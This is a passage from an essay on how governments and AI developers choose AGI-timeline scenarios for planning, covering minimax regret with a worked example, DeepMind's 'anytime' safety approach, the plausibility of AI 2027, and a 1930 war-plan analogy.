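The investments that are supposed to help in every scenario may also come too late in some of them. In their review, Sarma and his co-authors concede that many of their proposals might not mature in time if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect. A testing institute that needs five years to become competent does little good if AGI arrives in three. They conclude that governments should begin at once and prioritize whatever they can do quickly. But putting speed first changes which investments governments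 make first, so officials need some idea of how likely the shortest timelines are.

The review suggests observations that should make officials reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But it advises against making policy responses automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically.

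### Choosing the scenarios

Sarma and his co-authors want planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding. Plausibility is a judgement of likelihood. Planners cannot prepare for every imaginable scenario, so they have to leave most out, and they leave out alien invasions because they think them too improbable.

Under minimax regret, the choice of plan can depend heavily on which scenarios are included. In the first table, splitting was the clear choice. Suppose someone adds a third scenario, in which AGI arrives early and is much more dangerous, so that good preparation is worth far more. In this scenario, the early plan scores 30, the late plan 0 and splitting 15. The largest regret is now 10 for the early plan, 30 for the late plan and 15 for splitting, so the rule switches to the early plan. It would do so even if the new scenario had a one-in-a-billion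 chance of happening, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. A planner who thinks this absurd has to remove the scenario, and can justify that only by saying it is too unlikely.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies partly on forecasts to set its range of scenarios. It argues that many dates for AGI are plausible, including some before 2030, because existing forecasts vary widely and technology is hard to predict. It concludes that AI developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, which they could put in place if AGI came soon. The plan doesn't require a single date, but if every credible forecast pointed to the 2090s, a company would have little reason to keep such an approach ready.

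Likelihood also influenced the choice of scenario in *AI 2027*. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He acknowledged that detail makes a story less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Such a story can still reveal a weakness in a plan, but it would be a mistake to design a plan that works only if the story comes true.

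How precisely planners must judge a scenario's likelihood depends on how they use the scenario. In 1930 American officers approved a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. Writing a plan takes few resources, so they didn't have to think such a war was likely. But to decide how many ships to build for it instead of preparing for a war with Japan, they would have had to compare the chances of the two wars.
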